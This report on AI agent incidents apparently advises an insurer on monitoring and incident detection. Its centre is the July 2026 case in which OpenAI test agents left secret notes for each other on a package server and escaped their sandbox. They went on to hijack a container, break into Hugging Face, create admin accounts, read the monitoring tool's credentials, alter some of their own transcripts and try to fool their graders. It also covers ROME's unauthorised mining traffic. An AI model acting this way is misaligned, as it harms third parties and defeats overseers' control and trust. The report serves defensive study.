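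An attacker can mount a side-channel attack without opening the server. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research that traced the memory accesses of Intel's confidential virtual machines from the host. AMD considers such techniques known and outside its own threat model, and recommends writing software whose timing does not depend on secret data. Programmers can do this for a short encryption routine, but it would be much harder for an entire agent and its language model. Forough and colleagues found no systematic study of how much a model's memory accesses reveal when it runs on protected hardware.

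The insurer can limit what these attacks would expose by keeping the database credential at its own gateway and having the gateway release only the record for the open session. An attacker who defeated the hardware during the burst-pipe claim could then read that policyholder's record and conversation, but could not use the machine to query the rest of the database.

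## Who noticed past incidents, and from which records

Gateways, outside fingerprints and attested machines help a deployer only if somebody reads the records they produce. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although OpenAI had detailed records of what the agents were doing, it says it took nine days to find out that they were responsible, and that it found out by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

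### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access, but the agents used a shared software package server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Nobody had instructed them to attack anyone, so the case meets the definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA use.

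Once outside, the agents took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud platform Modal and worked from there. They then got into Hugging Face's production systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the dates below come from the same report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
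|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about network scanning. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After the package server fails, an alert leads responders to discover that someone has gained administrator control of it. They take it offline | 6 before |
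| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with a rebuilt server | 4 before |
| 11 July | The agents get into Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 after |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | 6 after |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls, and responders begin stopping the test | 8 after |
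| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 after |

Hugging Face ended the break-in after about two and a half days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company promised that serious signals would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been thinner. The break-in began on a weekend, and all three of OpenAI's alerts also came on a Saturday or Sunday.

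OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI states that this activity did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received this alert.

OpenAI had a better chance to respond to the alerts before the break-in. On 27 June, its responders found the right test and discovered that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. After the second alert, the responders closed the known routes, but the agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize how significant the message board was, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

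Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, citing Reuters, attributes the delay partly to the enormous amount of telemetry from simultaneous tests. This may explain why nobody spotted a particular agent in July, but not the decision on 27 June, when people had the relevant facts.

The date OpenAI learned that its agent was the source is also disputed. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI realised this on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post. That would shorten the delay from nine days to five. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives 20 July, but that timeline also comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it.

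### What each party could see

OpenAI had the fullest records, including the agents' transcripts with their chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The agents' messages, many in fairly plain English, were on OpenAI's own server. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Creating such an account normally leaves an entry in an audit log.

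Few people were reading these records. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of chains of thought on internal coding work, not on research tests. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and believes the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and its report gives no figure for the false alarms the system would have raised in the same weeks.

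OpenAI's records were also harder to use because many agents logged in to the package server with the same credential until early July, so login records alone would not have shown which agent did what. On 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, agents read a store of 956 secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials, but an intruder who had them might be able to interfere with later alerts.

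Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model found key material that previous agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in from its own security telemetry, which it sorts through with a language model. Several signals together revealed the compromise. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reposts the company's explanation that most of the agents' actions failed, and that these failures hid the successful ones.

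To reconstruct the incident, Hugging Face also used records from a machine it did not own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which says it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs. Hugging Face had retrieved the sandbox logs during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". The summary does not say whether Modal or its customer supplied these logs, or whether Hugging Face copied them itself. Hugging Face asked Modal on 13 July to lock the agents out of the sandbox, so it may have obtained the logs around then.

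Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, counts 17,613 actions by the agents. The true number is probably higher, because the company recovered only some of the agents' logs. If the container had expired or the agents had deleted their logs, Hugging Face would have had to rely mainly on records from its own side of the connection.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An insurer that plans to analyse its logs with a hosted model should therefore test in advance whether the model will process them.

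Even with this evidence, Hugging Face could not tell on 16 July which model had powered the agents. It later inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Researchers who read the agents' reasoning in the deployer's transcripts concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Only the transcripts gave direct evidence of why the agents acted as they did, since the host's logs just recorded their actions.

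Modal was best placed to see whether anything had escaped from its customer's container. It stated in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that its platform and isolation were not compromised and that the incident affected no other customer's workloads. The customer had put an application on the internet that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents' code stayed inside that customer's container. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, gave Bloomberg the same explanation, which appears in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

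Modal's account fits the other evidence, since agents that could submit code to an open application did not need to break the platform's isolation. Hugging Face also changed its description of the sandbox, from one on a third-party provider's infrastructure, in the copy skybrian reposted, to one run by a user of that provider, in the version Schneier quotes. But neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could inspect Modal's hosts, so the statement about isolation depends on Modal's own account.

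None of these accounts mentions Modal's customer noticing anything. The application belonged to an older security test, CyberGym, and one of CyberGym's creators told Bloomberg that he did not know who had set up the application.

Some evidence also survived outside these companies. According to *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a public repository had automatically captured some of the files the agents used. Outsiders could study these copies without asking OpenAI or Hugging Face for access.

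### How the two companies matched their cases

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced the agents' activity to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been leaving data. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account. On 20 July, they contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled and learned that the company had already replaced two during its own response.

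That match made a connection possible, but someone else could have stolen the same credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found both the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to match on all of these.

The two companies had been in contact three days earlier, when OpenAI asked about its own data. Hugging Face's public disclosure contained no server addresses or account names. If Hugging Face had already found the package server's address and had published it or mentioned it on 17 July, OpenAI could have recognised it immediately.

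An insurer can prepare for a call like this by keeping a list of the outbound addresses, accounts and credentials its agents use, so that it can quickly search for a match when another company reports an attack. On a hosted platform, many customers may share an outbound address, so the insurer would also need session identifiers or exact times, which it might have to request from the provider.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

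OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and working conditions. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

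They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They interviewed nine researchers and could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that drove most of the attack.

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the main message board. To check whether the set was complete, Wijk and colleagues chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity on the board, partly because container resets had removed some of it. This is a good way to compare two records of the same events. However, OpenAI supplied both records,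 and agents that communicated only elsewhere would not have appeared in either.

The investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so nobody could read them all. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents, for most of the analysis. This work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues caught errors in the model's work and accept that it could have misled them without their noticing.

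OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or OpenAI's own response. Their work is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot establish when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

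Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. In a report that Wijk and colleagues had not seen before publication, OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

An auditor should assume a capable agent may be able to falsify its own transcript, even one kept in a tamper-evident log, and should compare the transcript with records the agent cannot control.

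### ROME and the cloud firewall

In an earlier case, researchers at Alibaba trained ROME, a model for agents, by having it practise tasks with real tools on Alibaba Cloud. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

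The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own telemetry and the agent's training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code, although nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency.

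The firewall had no information about the agent's tasks, so it could not identify the agent as the cause. The training records had enough information to do so, but nobody had searched them for this behaviour. The researchers and the cloud provider belong to the same corporate group, which may have made the investigation easier. An outside customer could buy a similar firewall service, but would still need its own record of tool calls to find the cause.

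### Microsoft's email intrusion and its missing logs

In 2023, a Microsoft customer discovered an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge logins to customers' email. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in 2024 by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people affected.

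The US State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries in a log of each time someone accessed a mail item. This log came with the more expensive licence the department paid for, but not with cheaper ones. Microsoft's logging system recorded the hackers' access correctly, even though they held one of the company's most sensitive keys. A compromised provider can therefore produce accurate logs if the intruder does not control the system that writes them.

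Microsoft later made the mailbox log available with its standard licences and extended the default retention of standard audit logs from 90 to 180 days. It never established how the hackers had obtained the key, and it no longer had logs from which it could have found out. In September 2024, it reported that it now keeps security logs for its identity systems for two years.

Between 2 and 19 September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software stopped some customers' logs from reaching storage. The missing records included some sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and some data for Sentinel, its security monitoring product. Microsoft's own engineers had introduced the bug while fixing another problem in the logging system.

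A customer whose alerts depended on those logs might have received fewer alerts, which could look like two weeks with little suspicious activity. Microsoft reversed the change and said it had informed everyone affected, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies with missing data that had received no notice. The logging gaps in Copilot and Copilot Studio came after this fix.

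The insurer could detect a loss of sign-in records by having a test account sign in every hour and checking that each sign-in reaches its copy of the log.

### Who noticed first

| Incident | Who or what noticed first | From which record | What later explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | Several security signals from its own platform | The agents' logs on the outside sandbox, then OpenAI's transcripts |
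| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, June–July 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring systems | An alert after the server failed | Unauthorised accounts and settings on the server |
| ROME's unauthorised traffic | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Network traffic | The agent's training records |
| Microsoft email intrusion, 2023 | The US State Department, a customer | A mailbox log that Microsoft sold with a more expensive licence | Microsoft's investigation, which could not explain how the hackers got the key |

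In these cases, the first effective alarm came from network traffic, a failing server, a mailbox log or a combination of platform signals. Investigators later used the agents' own transcripts to work out which agent was responsible and why. The transcripts may have helped only later partly because of who was looking. At OpenAI, people left detailed transcripts unread, so its experience doesn't show that a monitor reading them would have failed.

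For the claims agent, the insurer should look for similar warning signs: traffic to an unfamiliar address, a policy lookup with no open session, or an unexpected new account. It can record the first two at its own gateway and database. The third may depend on the provider's identity log, so the insurer should check that the log is enabled and that someone receives its alerts at weekends.

The first warning could also be an email from a company that the agent has attacked. An alert has little value if the person who receives it cannot judge how serious it is or reach someone who can. The insurer should publish an address for such reports and give whoever answers them the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June which test was causing the trouble, but the test continued.

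### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The public learns about an incident only if someone notices it, connects it to an agent or intruder, and decides to publish. Noisy incidents are more likely to meet all three conditions. Someone will eventually notice hundreds of agents testing thousands of routes, or a server that stops working, but probably not the copying of one policy record from a microVM's memory.

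Published cases can greatly overstate the share of incidents that are noisy. Suppose that 50 noisy and 50 quiet incidents happen in a year. If companies detect 60% of the noisy ones and 2% of the quiet ones, and publish half of those they detect, the public will hear of an average of 15 noisy incidents and 0.5 quiet ones. Someone who relied on published cases would conclude that about 97% of incidents were noisy, when the true share was half.

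Published detection delays are also too short on average because they leave out intrusions that are still undiscovered. OpenAI's nine-day delay can be included because the company eventually found the connection.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI publicly described its alerts of 27 June and 5 July only after the break-in became news. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, outsiders might not have learned of either alert. *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack* reports that nearly every leading AI company announced unauthorised actions by its models within a week or two, after removing the public traces. One disclosure may have prompted other companies to search their records or admit what they had already found, so the cluster of announcements is poor evidence that incidents suddenly became more common.

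The organizations in these cases are also unusual. OpenAI, Hugging Face, Alibaba and the State Department have security teams, and some could compare several independent logs. A small insurer with one agent and default logging might have missed the same events. The sandbox flaws that researchers disclosed have no known victims, but a victim might not have kept records that would show the exploit.

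None of the incidents in the table involved a provider's employee secretly reading a customer's agent session. An insurer cannot infer from this that such access is rare, because a provider that discovered it might not disclose it.
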